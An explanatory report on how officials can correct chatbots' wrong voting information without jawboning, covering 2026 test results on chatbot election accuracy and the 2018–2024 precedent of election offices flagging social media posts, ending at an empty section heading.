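# Government coordination with AI developers on factual accuracy, and the risk of jawboning

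## How a chatbot's answer gets corrected, and what officials can do about it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer questions that people used to take to an election office, a clinic or a search engine, and some of the answers are wrong. Public offices often have the right answer and can pass it to the companies that build the chatbots. But governments also regulate those companies, buy from them and criticise them, so a helpful correction can become pressure. Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on a private company to change what it says or carries. Voting offers the clearest examples of both help and pressure, and a registration deadline is among the simplest facts a government produces.

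Nevada has let people register on the day they vote since 2019. In 2024 the US broadcaster PBS reported on a workshop that tested five chatbots. Four of them wrongly answered that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. Francisco Aguilar, who oversees Nevada's elections as secretary of state, took part in the workshop and said the result scared him. A voter who believed the answer could have stayed home despite being entitled to register and vote.

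### Where the wrong date comes from

Old training data is the most obvious possible cause of a wrong answer. The language model behind a chatbot learns from a fixed body of text that ends on some date, called its knowledge cutoff, so the text doesn't include later rule changes. Cutoffs vary widely even among one company's models. In mid-2026, those listed by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ranged from August 2023 to January 2026.

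The cutoff can't fully explain what happened in Nevada, though. Same-day registration was about five years old, and the chatbots of 2024 had learned from plenty of text written after 2019. More likely, the training data contained many years of pages with the old deadline and only a few years of pages with the new one. The same thing seems to happen elsewhere. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found models still giving Minnesota's old rule on who may witness an absentee ballot, which the state had changed in 2024.

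Most chatbots can also look up web pages or a database while they answer, a step called retrieval. This helps if the model does the lookup and the page is good. Answers that cited no source were much less likely to be complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think this is probably because the model hadn't searched. Official pages can also be out of date, since old PDFs and pages from earlier elections may stay live for years. In 2026, Arizona voters have five calendar days after Election Day to fix a mismatched ballot signature, but five of the six models gave the earlier limit of five business days. Since nearly every model made the same mistake, the most likely explanation is that the current rule was hard to find.

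Some reliable sites block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. These figures cover news sites, not election offices, and they don't establish that chatbots end up citing worse sources, but they do show that reputable news sites are less open to crawlers. Sites can also block crawlers by accident. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warns advertisers that web protection services sometimes block its crawlers by mistake. An election office that uses such a service could disappear from ChatGPT's search results without its staff noticing.

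Chatbots can also confuse places. *AI and Elections*, from the advocacy group States United, lists the wrong state, the wrong year and an outdated source among the errors that can make a voter miss a deadline. There is a Kansas City in both Missouri and Kansas, and about thirty states have a Washington County. If a question names only the city or county, the chatbot has to guess the state and may give the deadline for the wrong one.

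Better pages would not fix every error. In Ohio, which has layered, conditional rules, accuracy varied so much between models that de la Fuente and colleagues blame the models' uneven ability more than the sources.

### Where a correction can enter

Retraining is the most thorough way to correct a chatbot's answer, and the slowest. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and training data through June. That is a quick turnaround, but the training data would still miss a deadline changed in August. In October, all four current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* had the same June cutoff, so none had learned of any rule that changed in the four months before the November 3 midterm elections. A retrained model carries the correction into every product that runs on it, including those built by other companies, but older models still in service remain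 uncorrected. Developers publish a cutoff date but no list of new facts, so people outside the company can check for a correction only by asking the question again.

An instruction is far quicker. Developers put a block of text, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation in their own apps, and they can rewrite it at any time. The programmer Simon Willison, who compares these prompts across versions, points to one example in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). A line in the older model's prompt told it who the US president was, because without it the model would deny that Donald Trump held the office. Anthropic dropped the line once a newer model's training data made it unnecessary. In August 2026 Willison (2026) posted a longer notice of the same kind, about US export controls that had briefly taken two Claude models off the market after their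 training data ended.

This works for one president, but it would work badly for the deadlines of fifty states and thousands of local jurisdictions, which would be too much for any prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates apply to the company's web, desktop and phone apps but not to the API, the connection through which other companies build on the model. A voter using another company's product built on Claude would therefore not get the fix.

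Outsiders can sometimes see a chatbot's instructions, and it matters when they can. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its public system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company removed the line after users pointed it out. That July, xAI posted another prompt change on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Willison (2025) recorded. Willison has since called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes its prompts, which seems to overlook xAI. But Anthropic does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on, and election questions are the sort that trigger a search.

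When a chatbot draws on web search, both its developer and a government office can help correct its answers. The developer can rank official sites above others, and the office can fix its own page. Fixing the page takes minutes, plus the time until crawlers revisit it. As a rough guide, OpenAI says its search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change in a site's robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may read. OpenAI also runs separate crawlers for search and training, so an office can allow its pages to be used for search but not for training. A corrected page can reach every chatbot that searches the web, and anyone can read it. The developer's ranking is much harder to inspect, although the links under an answer give some clue.

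Correcting a web page has no effect on the answers a chatbot gives from memory, without searching the web. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web on 92 and 95 percent of test questions about the midterms, which leaves 8 and 5 percent answered from memory.

A data feed avoids the search for a web page because the chatbot draws its answer from a maintained database of deadlines and polling places. Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that compiles voting information, supplied ChatGPT's feed for the midterms, and answers that use it include links to official sources, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Richardson (2026) explains in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google draws on state and local governments as well as Democracy Works. Once a feed is running, a correction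 can reach the chatbot as soon as someone enters it in the database. Setting up the feed takes longer. OpenAI had announced its feed by June and reported it live on October 20, two weeks before the vote. A feed also reaches only the products that connect to it. Users can check an answer against the official link, but they can't see whether the database entry has changed since the day before.

A banner leaves the chatbot's answer unchanged and shows users a better source next to it. Anthropic has used one since 2024. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) acknowledged the reason, which was that the company did not train its models often enough to supply real-time election information. Claude.ai users who ask about registration or polling places get a link to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site. States United likes this design because the banner is separate from the generated text and so doesn't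 depend on the model being right. But a wrong date may still appear above the banner, stated confidently, and a hurried reader may stop there.

The bluntest way to correct a chatbot is to make it refuse questions on a whole subject. A company can do this overnight, and users can see that there is no answer, but not why. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that, in a quick test in June 2026, Google's default search still left out AI answers on elections, while its Gemini app and AI Mode answered the same kind of question. Refusal removes correct deadlines along with false ones. States United noted that when Google's AI summaries became lists of links in February 2026, they also lost the sentences that had directed voters to their state's election site. The group asked Google's AI why and got an answer about accuracy and revenue, which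 is weak evidence of the company's reasons.

If a date changes in October, the realistic ways to correct a chatbot's answer are the web page, the instruction and the feed, and officials fully control only the web page.

### Which officials, and which facts

According to the Minnesota Secretary of State, local officials run US elections with support and oversight from a state agency. Procedures vary widely by state. The federal government has a smaller role. Congress can legislate on federal elections, and the Election Assistance Commission issues voluntary guidelines. The extent of the president's power is disputed. In August 2026 the Supreme Court let an executive order restricting mail voting go ahead for the time being. It held that the states that sued lacked standing (an injury from the order that a court could remedy) and did not decide whether the order was legal (St. George, 2026,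 *What's next after Supreme Court clears path for Trump mail-in ballot order*).

This division of labour matters because it settles who is entitled to correct whom. An administrative fact, such as a registration deadline, is one that a public office sets or certifies. States United observes that the office that publishes the deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. If a chatbot gives a different date from the office's, the chatbot is almost always wrong. A contested claim, such as the claim that mail voting invites fraud, is one whose truth does not depend on any office's decision. A secretary of state's office may know a great deal about it, but may also be mistaken or partisan.

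The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. State sites contain errors, and courts change rules, sometimes against the wishes of the officials who have to publish them. In 2026, several models produced warnings for Pennsylvanians that a missing date on the outer envelope could invalidate a mail ballot, though a court had ruled in 2025 that a date defect alone cannot disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. An office that was slow to update its site after such a ruling, or that hoped to see it overturned, could give a chatbot an "administrative fact" that was no longer true.

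### From publishing a date to passing a law

The mildest thing officials can do is publish information themselves, which doesn't involve asking any company to do anything. They can keep their web pages current, remove outdated PDFs and make sure crawlers can read the site. Some offices go further and run their own assistant, as the Arizona Secretary of State does with BallotBot.

The next step is to inform a company, for instance that a deadline has moved. Flagging goes further, with the official reporting a particular answer as false or as a breach of the company's own rules. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election offices regularly test chatbots with voters' questions and report errors through the developers' feedback channels. The company can check a report about an administrative fact against the statute or the official calendar, but when the claim is contested, the official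 is asking the company to take the government's side in an argument.

Public criticism is more forceful, because a company can lose reputation and customers. It is also open, so the public can judge the critic too. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, Lakier counts public criticism and appeals to a company's sense of civic duty among the informal powers that Americans have mostly regarded as a normal part of holding office.

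Contracts are harder to classify. An agency that buys a chatbot for its website can reasonably require it to use the agency's own deadlines. Making the purchase depend on what the company's chatbot tells the general public would be quite different. Governments have used contracts as leverage before. Lakier recounts that in the early 1960s critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning the steel companies when he used the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to hold down prices.

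The next step is to threaten an investigation, a fine, a lost licence or a hostile new rule. US courts treat jawboning as unlawful coercion when official conduct, taken in context, conveys a threat of punishment in order to suppress or change protected speech. Jawboning also includes milder conduct. In a letter to a Senate committee, the law scholar Volokh (2025) distinguishes persuasion, which relies on an official's reasoning and credibility, from coercion, which relies on fear of retaliation. Officials have good reasons to use persuasion. They may tell a newspaper that an article it is about to print is false and supply the evidence, and the editors may be glad to have it. An election office does much the same when it sends OpenAI the right date.

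A request and a threat can use the same words. A company may hear an unspoken "or else" in a polite request from an official who regulates it, and Volokh thinks such officials therefore have to take more care to show that they aren't making a threat. By that reasoning, a county clerk with no power over the company can be blunter than an attorney general.

Legislation is at the top of the scale because a company has to obey a law but can ignore an email. It isn't the most worrying item on the list, though, because a bill has a text, a vote and a date, and a company or a user can challenge it in court. A phone call leaves much less of a record. The danger of abuse therefore doesn't rise in step with the force of an official act, and the middle of the scale most needs watching, because officials there can put real pressure on a company while leaving little record of it.

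Regular contact also risks capture, in which one side gradually bends the other to its interests. Officials might start by correcting a model's answers about deadlines and end up steering its answers on matters where they have a stake. Companies can also influence election offices. OpenAI has offered state election authorities free special access to its cyber defence models and has arranged briefings through the National Association of Secretaries of State. Google gives election officials free security tools. Election offices have good reason to accept because hackers frequently target them, and none of this is evidence of a bargain. But a secretary of state whose systems depend on a company's free protection may hesitate to announce that the company's chatbot is giving voters the wrong date.

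## How often chatbots gave wrong voting information before the 2026 midterms

Between September 2025 and October 2026, at least five organisations asked the leading chatbots election questions and graded the answers. The share of answers with a factual error ranged from zero to nearly 36 percent. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the testers asked different questions and defined a wrong answer differently.

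Three of the organisations asked questions that a voter might ask an election office. States United, which supports state officials directly, tested ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google's search results. De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported on the largest test, with more than 150,000 answers. Gardner's group, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from the firm Dewey Digital.

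The other two organisations had different aims. *Introducing NewsBench* describes how Forum AI, a startup that audits chatbots, tested their handling of news. The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University's law school, tested whether chatbots would endorse conspiracy theories about elections. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the Brennan Center's study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

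| Test | Date | Products | Questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Registration and election dates in six states, in English | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google 6.9% |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Also mail voting, polling places and candidates, in three states, in English | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI models | 15 voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish | English 12%, Spanish 18% |
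| Gardner | Oct 2026 sample | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products | Voting rules, in English, with some questions in Spanish | 13.9% |
| Forum AI | Reported May 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | News and public affairs | Nearly 36% on elections |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | Feb–Aug 2026 | Major chatbots | Conspiracy theories about elections | About a third |

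### What the testers asked

*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by The Star, reports Forum AI's estimate that chatbots are wrong about one in three times on "voting-relevant" topics. This is the highest overall error rate but the least useful to someone who wants to vote, because the topics include public opinion, Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures. A wrong answer about Iran's navy, for example, can leave a person's ability to vote unaffected. In another of the errors, Claude credited two quotes about campaign strategy to a congressman who had died months earlier. The story also put Grok's error rate on election questions at nearly 52 percent.

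Forum AI's 90 percent failure rate for election answers includes political slant and poor choice of sources as well as factual mistakes, so it isn't a factual error rate.

Answers about the news also tend to contain more statements that could be false. If each statement had a 2 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with three statements would have about a 6 percent chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty would have about a 33 percent chance. Forum AI and States United both failed an answer for a single false statement, so some of the gap between their results may come from differences in answer length.

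The Brennan Center's figure also needs careful interpretation. The team ran its study between February and August 2026, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Testers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about rigged machines and fake ballots, and kept pushing when the chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but about a third of the answers contained a factual error, and half had either an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Norden told Hendrix that the team was not studying practical questions about how or where to vote. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so the chatbots may have cited pages that once existed.

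Voting questions range from easy to hard. In its first round, States United asked chatbots only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote harder questions after consulting current and former election officials, and about half of the questions were specific to one state. They also chose several states because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn that chatbots may typically perform better nationwide.

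The wording of a question can also affect how complete a chatbot's answer is. In Utah, a voter has to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained that a ballot without it could still be counted if the signature matched. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is unlikely to ask about it directly.

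### What they counted as wrong

States United checked each answer against official state websites and marked it inaccurate if any verifiable claim was incorrect. It recorded omissions separately and did not count them as errors. In the second round, ChatGPT named only real candidates for governor and had a zero error rate, but it left declared candidates out of 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running.

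The zero also includes answers that could hardly have been wrong, because Google changed its format during the second round and at least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links with no statement to check. The questions and the states also changed. Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin were dropped after the first round, and North Carolina was later among the three states where ISD found the lowest accuracy. Arizona, which was also among those three, remained, so an easier set of states can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT and Google probably did improve over the winter, but the drop from 8 percent to zero isn't a reliable measure of how much.

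De la Fuente and colleagues sorted answers into more categories. Of the English answers, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were unclear or left something out, 6 percent gave outdated information and 6 percent contained another inaccuracy. The researchers describe the last two groups, 12 percent together, as the answers that could meaningfully mislead a voter.

That may be too generous to the incomplete answers. ISD's coding guide defines them as answers with a correct core that could still leave a voter with a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. By that definition, the share of English answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is closer to 29 percent. But de la Fuente and colleagues say that some of the omissions were minor, so the true figure is presumably between the two. Finding it would require rechecking each answer.

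In Gardner's October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The 13.9 percent figure is close to ISD's 12 percent in both meaning and size, though the match is partly luck because the two groups tested different sets of products four months apart. Still, for practical questions in English, "about one answer in seven or eight states something wrong" summarizes the evidence better than either zero or 36 percent.

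The format of a question can change how accurately a chatbot answers it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's BBC stories. The best systems got over 90 percent right when they could choose from a list of answers, but scored 11 to 13 percent lower when they had to write their own. The second format is closer to how voters use chatbots, since voters don't supply a list of possible answers.

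Graders make mistakes as well. Two researchers collected States United's second-round answers by hand, and seven analysts graded the answers to ISD's voter questions after a language model had looked for possible errors. Forum AI used AI judges for grading and adjusted them until they agreed with its panel of experts 86 percent of the time. The judges still disagreed with the experts in about one case in seven, which is a lot of noise in a test whose main finding is an error in about one case in three.

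### Search, product and date

Web search makes a large difference. De la Fuente and colleagues had it switched on, but the models didn't always use it. Only about a third of the answers without a citation were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. A test with search switched off would therefore probably produce much worse results, and would be a poor guide to the products most people use.

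ISD also tested five of its six models through the API rather than the apps voters use. For the sixth, Meta's, the researchers typed the questions into the chatbot by hand. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that API answers may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. This matters most for Claude, because its app links to TurboVote in a banner outside the answer, and the API wouldn't show that banner. A Claude user who saw a wrong deadline in the app could still have found the right one through the link.

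The date of the test matters for a similar reason. ISD collected its answers in June, before OpenAI reported that its voting data feed was live, and de la Fuente and colleagues say their results may not fully reflect such arrangements. Gardner's October sample shows no obvious improvement. About one in ten of its ChatGPT answers on voting questions was wrong or outdated, while in June 89 percent of ChatGPT's English answers were accurate and complete, so at most 11 percent could have been outright errors. But the feed went live only on October 20 and Gardner published on October 26, so much of the sample may have been collected too early to benefit. Only a test from the last week of the campaign could settle whether the feed reduced errors.

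Older results are useful mainly as history. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes a January 2024 session in which more than 40 election officials and other experts graded five models and judged half of the answers inaccurate. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which companies have long since replaced. A concern raised in AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) remains more relevant than that error rate. The report focused less on any single major falsehood than on the risk that hundreds of small mistakes might make voters give up in frustration.

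### Which chatbot, and what the companies replied

According to Gardner, a voter's choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the question did. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, which is only an assumption, the other four averaged about 7 percent, and the overall rate of 13.9 percent describes hardly any of the products well.

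The products' rankings were more consistent across tests than their error rates. ChatGPT was the most accurate product in both ISD's test and Forum AI's. In ISD's test, 89 percent of ChatGPT's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 84 percent for Gemini, 66 percent for Grok and 64 percent for Claude. Forum AI found errors in about 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers on all topics, 25 percent of Gemini's, 41 percent of Claude's and 43 percent of Grok's. Three groups using different questions and graders all ranked Claude well behind ChatGPT, so one group's method is unlikely to explain the result.

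De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately tested the versions of the models that each company offers for free. They report that the more expensive models gave more complete answers, with an average answer costing them 17.5 cents from ChatGPT's model and 1.7 cents from DeepSeek's. They infer that people who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get incomplete or inaccurate guidance, but because the tested versions were free, the results aren't evidence about the difference between free and paid versions. The pattern, which covers only five models, suggests that some companies spend more on each free answer than others do.

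The day before the election, Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* on a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, which got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". That rate is alarming, but it is a maximum, so voters can't tell from it how often to expect an error.

When Bloomberg asked for comment on Forum AI's findings, Anthropic said that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing political views even-handedly. The Star carried no comment from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Asking for the data is reasonable, particularly because an AI model did the grading. But even-handedness answers the charge of bias without explaining the factual errors, since a chatbot that treats both parties fairly can still give voters the wrong deadline.

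The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published its study. Norden told Hendrix that the companies had so far been receptive to talking, though the center had not advised any of them before. ISD offers researchers its full set of answers and grades on request, so a company that disputes those results can check them.

### What a thousand answers would contain

In Gardner's October sample, about 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated something outdated or inaccurate, and about 5.9% could mislead someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Gardner doesn't say whether all the misleading answers were also counted as outdated or inaccurate. They may not have been, because an answer can omit a step without stating anything false. If they were, about 8% of answers contained errors that were unlikely to keep anyone from voting.

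At their individual rates, Claude would give about 330 wrong or outdated answers per thousand, Copilot about 250 and ChatGPT about 100.

The harm depends on whether the error makes the rules look looser or stricter than they are. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, and Arizona voters had until Sunday, November 8, to fix a mismatched signature, but most models gave the outdated deadline of Tuesday, November 10. Anyone who waited until those last two days would have lost their vote. The mistaken warning about undated mail ballots in Pennsylvania was less harmful, since a voter who believed it would have written the date. It could hurt only someone who had already mailed an undated ballot and concluded that it wouldn't count. Minnesota's old witness rule falls in between. Most people can find a registered voter to sign, but someone who couldn't might have given up, even though any adult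 US citizen could have signed.

None of these studies measured how many votes were lost. One of the 59 answers would prevent a vote only if the person asking was eligible and willing to vote, believed the answer, did not check it, and could not fix the mistake afterwards. If one in ten of those answers stopped someone from voting, about six votes would be lost per 1,000 answers. If one in a hundred did, fewer than one would be lost. The tests do not show which guess is closer.

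It's also unclear how many people ask chatbots about voting. In a 2026 poll reported in Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check*, only 9 percent of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. But States United cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 60 percent of US adults said they read the AI summaries above their search results. Many of them may get voting information from AI without thinking they had asked for it. The testers also compared chatbots only with the official rules, not with the sources some voters would otherwise rely on, such as an old leaflet or a relative.

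### Where official data would help most

Every model in ISD's test did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish overall, and from 77 percent to 50 percent in Minnesota. On the question of whether a voter can vote by mail, only 42 percent of Spanish answers were complete and correct, 35 points fewer than in English. Most of the decline came from omissions. Spanish answers tended to give the main point but leave out the deadline or exception that voters needed to act on it. Literal translation added to the confusion, for instance by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

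Gardner found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32 percent of the time when asked about voting in Spanish, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. Either the Spanish pages don't exist or the chatbots don't find them. In both cases the chatbot has to translate legal terms itself. Election offices that have already translated those terms can provide their translations.

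Official data alone won't close the gap between English and Spanish answers. Models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, yet their Spanish answers were less complete. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore want developers to test Spanish answers for completeness, and doubt that general improvements to the models will be enough. The English results also give reason not to expect too much from official sources. ChatGPT and Gemini were the two most accurate products, although government sites made up 95 percent of ChatGPT's citations on voter questions and only 38 percent of Gemini's.

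The case for official data is clearer for local information, which the tests barely covered. Only two of ISD's 150 voter questions named a county, one in North Carolina and one in Texas. States United asked for the closest polling place in each state. ChatGPT couldn't identify one without the voter's address, and it mentioned an official state site in 88.2 percent of those answers, compared with 33.6 percent of its answers to other questions. Across all questions, ChatGPT mentioned a state site 39.4 percent of the time, and Google's written summaries did so 55.6 percent of the time. Because Google's bare lists of links never did, States United could report that voters reached official sites less than half the time.

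Candidate lists may need official data even more, because they change with every filing and withdrawal. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor, and every written answer about that race left someone out. The answers relied heavily on Wikipedia and almost never linked to a state election site. States United wants developers to connect their products to states' filing records.

Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) argues that when an election office publishes no usable data, chatbots make up an answer from whatever they have found instead of declining to answer. Democracy Works supplies such data, so it has an interest in the argument, but the outdated Arizona deadline in ISD's test also supports it. De la Fuente and colleagues add that developers tend to make their data arrangements before major national elections. Primaries, off-year contests and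 local races get less of that attention, and less press coverage that could supply a chatbot with the right answer.

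## Election officials' reports to social media companies, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, election offices reported users' posts containing wrong voting information to Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, often through a federal agency or a nonprofit. This reporting is the nearest precedent for official corrections to chatbots, and it ended in lawsuits, congressional investigations and closures. Unlike removing a post, though, correcting a registration deadline in a chatbot's answer usually doesn't silence an author with a right to speak.

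### How a report reached a platform

The United States has about 10,000 state and local election offices, and few of them had a contact at Twitter or staff to search for false posts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered to forward their reports to social media companies. Congress had created CISA within the Department of Homeland Security in November 2018 to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, which has included voting systems since the 2016 election. CISA took over a task force on foreign influence that the department had set up in March 2018.

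A local official would email a false post to CISA, which forwarded it to the right company. The company then compared the post with its own rules and decided what to do. CISA staff called this "switchboarding". *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, released by the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority in autumn 2025, reproduces a 2020 exchange in which a Maryland election official emailed a few tweets about mail ballots to Brian Scully, who led the CISA team. Scully forwarded them to Twitter, which replied immediately that it would escalate them and later wrote that it had acted on them for breaking its rules.

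CISA forwarded few reports. NTD's *National Security Officials Worked to Flag Election ‘Misinformation’ for Social Media Companies* quotes Scully's sworn estimate that his team, working in shifts, forwarded about 200 emails over the whole election. An email could list several posts, so the team probably flagged more than 200 posts.

Election officials could also send reports through the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which connected state and local offices with one another and with companies. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, ran the EI-ISAC and received tens of millions of dollars a year from the federal government. An official could send one report to the EI-ISAC, and its staff would find the right platform. The nonprofit also tried to build a web portal for these reports, but the portal never got past a test version, partly because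 the companies said one system couldn't work across all their platforms. Some states, including California, dealt with the companies directly. California's reports to Twitter led to a lawsuit.

CISA also met regularly with the companies, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its emails to platforms included a disclaimer, quoted by Volokh, that CISA "neither has nor seeks the ability to remove or edit" content on the platforms.

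### The Election Integrity Partnership

In 2020 a group of researchers joined this system. The Stanford Internet Observatory had paid for four students to work as volunteer interns at CISA, where they noticed that election offices had nobody to assess false claims about their work. The students suggested filling this gap to the observatory's leaders, who presented the idea to CISA on July 9. The Election Integrity Partnership began on July 26, a hundred days before the election. Its members were the observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis firm Graphika, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

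The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) describes how the partnership handled suspected falsehoods. Each one became a "ticket" in a shared database, and a ticket could cover one post or hundreds of links. A junior analyst archived the material and looked for an outside fact-check. A senior analyst traced where the claim came from and how far it spread. A manager then decided whether to alert a platform, ask election officials for the facts, publish something or keep watching. The staff grew to 120 analysts by election week.

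Most tickets came from these analysts, who monitored particular states, communities and platforms. Outsiders could also submit them. The EI-ISAC sent in the reports it had received from election officials, and the partnership sent its analysis back. Civil society groups such as Common Cause and the NAACP also had access, as did the Democratic National Committee and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda.

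The partnership accepted four kinds of material: false information about voting procedures, content that deterred people from voting, encouragement of fraud, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. It excluded attacks on a candidate's character. Analysts were supposed to alert a platform only when a post appeared to break that platform's published rules. Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit, Nextdoor, Discord and Pinterest took part. The partnership had no contact with Parler, Gab or 4chan.

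### What the counts show

Between September 3 and November 19, 2020, the partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope. It shared 363 of them with at least one outside organisation, such as a platform or the EI-ISAC. Twitter received 220, Facebook 158, Google 46 and TikTok 40, and some tickets went to several companies. These four companies confirmed that they were looking into 76 to 90 percent of the tickets they received.

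Judging by the totals, about one ticket in six came from government. The Center for Internet Security filed 101 tickets, or 16 percent, most of which originated with election officials. The partnership's own analysts created 79 percent. The remaining 5 percent or so came from other outside groups, only some of them public bodies, so the government's share was at most about a fifth.

In December the partnership used a computer program to check whether platforms had acted on 4,832 links from its tickets. It found that platforms had acted on 35 percent, labelling 21 percent, removing 13 percent and putting 1 percent behind a warning. The other 65 percent showed no visible action. If those percentages hold for the full set, about 630 links were removed and about 1,000 were labelled. The removal figure may be too high because the program couldn't tell whether the platform or the author had deleted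 a post. The program also couldn't detect when a platform showed a post to fewer people, so the 65 percent figure may be too high as well.

The subjects of the tickets matter more than the total. Only 21 percent concerned voting procedures, while about 72 percent concerned attempts to discredit the results, including claims of fraud or malfeasance. Many of these claims were false, but judging them often depended on knowing what had happened in a particular counting room or deciding how much an actual mistake mattered. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42 percent of tickets. The system could have been limited to administrative facts, but it mostly handled contested claims.

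The tickets that came through the Center for Internet Security more often concerned how to vote and how officials counted ballots, and they made up half of all the tickets about fake official accounts. One seemingly unobjectionable ticket reported an email that impersonated the federal Election Assistance Commission and sent Arizona voters to a fake voting site, which asked for their Social Security numbers.

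### Links to official pages

Platforms also showed voters official information without removing anything. Facebook opened a Voting Information Center in August 2020, with deadlines and links to state election sites, and linked to it from posts about voting. Google showed voting instructions above its search results, using data from Democracy Works.

Facebook reported that 140 million people had visited its voting information center, 33 million of them on Election Day, and estimated that it had helped 4.5 million people register. The registration estimate is much less reliable than the visit count. Facebook calculated, for a few states, how often people who clicked through went on to register, then extrapolated from those results, and some of those people would have registered anyway. The visit count doesn't show that anyone learned a correct date.

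Better evidence on effect comes from an experiment Facebook ran during the 2010 midterms, which Robert Bond and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012. About 60 million users saw a message with a link to polling places, a button to report having voted, and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message. According to public voting records, users who saw the message without the pictures voted at the same rate as those who saw no message. Adding the pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points.

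A link to official information may not bring more people to the polls by itself. But the main reason to provide one is to prevent mistakes such as going to the wrong polling place, and helping someone who already planned to vote avoid that mistake would not show up as extra turnout.

According to the Election Integrity Partnership, labeling and removing posts sometimes fed the belief that platforms were hiding the truth, and fact-checks could draw attention to the claims they corrected. Public statements by officials were useful even when platforms removed nothing. The fact-checks that analysts cited most often were Twitter threads and Facebook posts, many from government accounts. An election office that posted a correction publicly therefore helped the researchers, the platforms and voters, and anyone could check what it had said.

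### The critics' case against the documents

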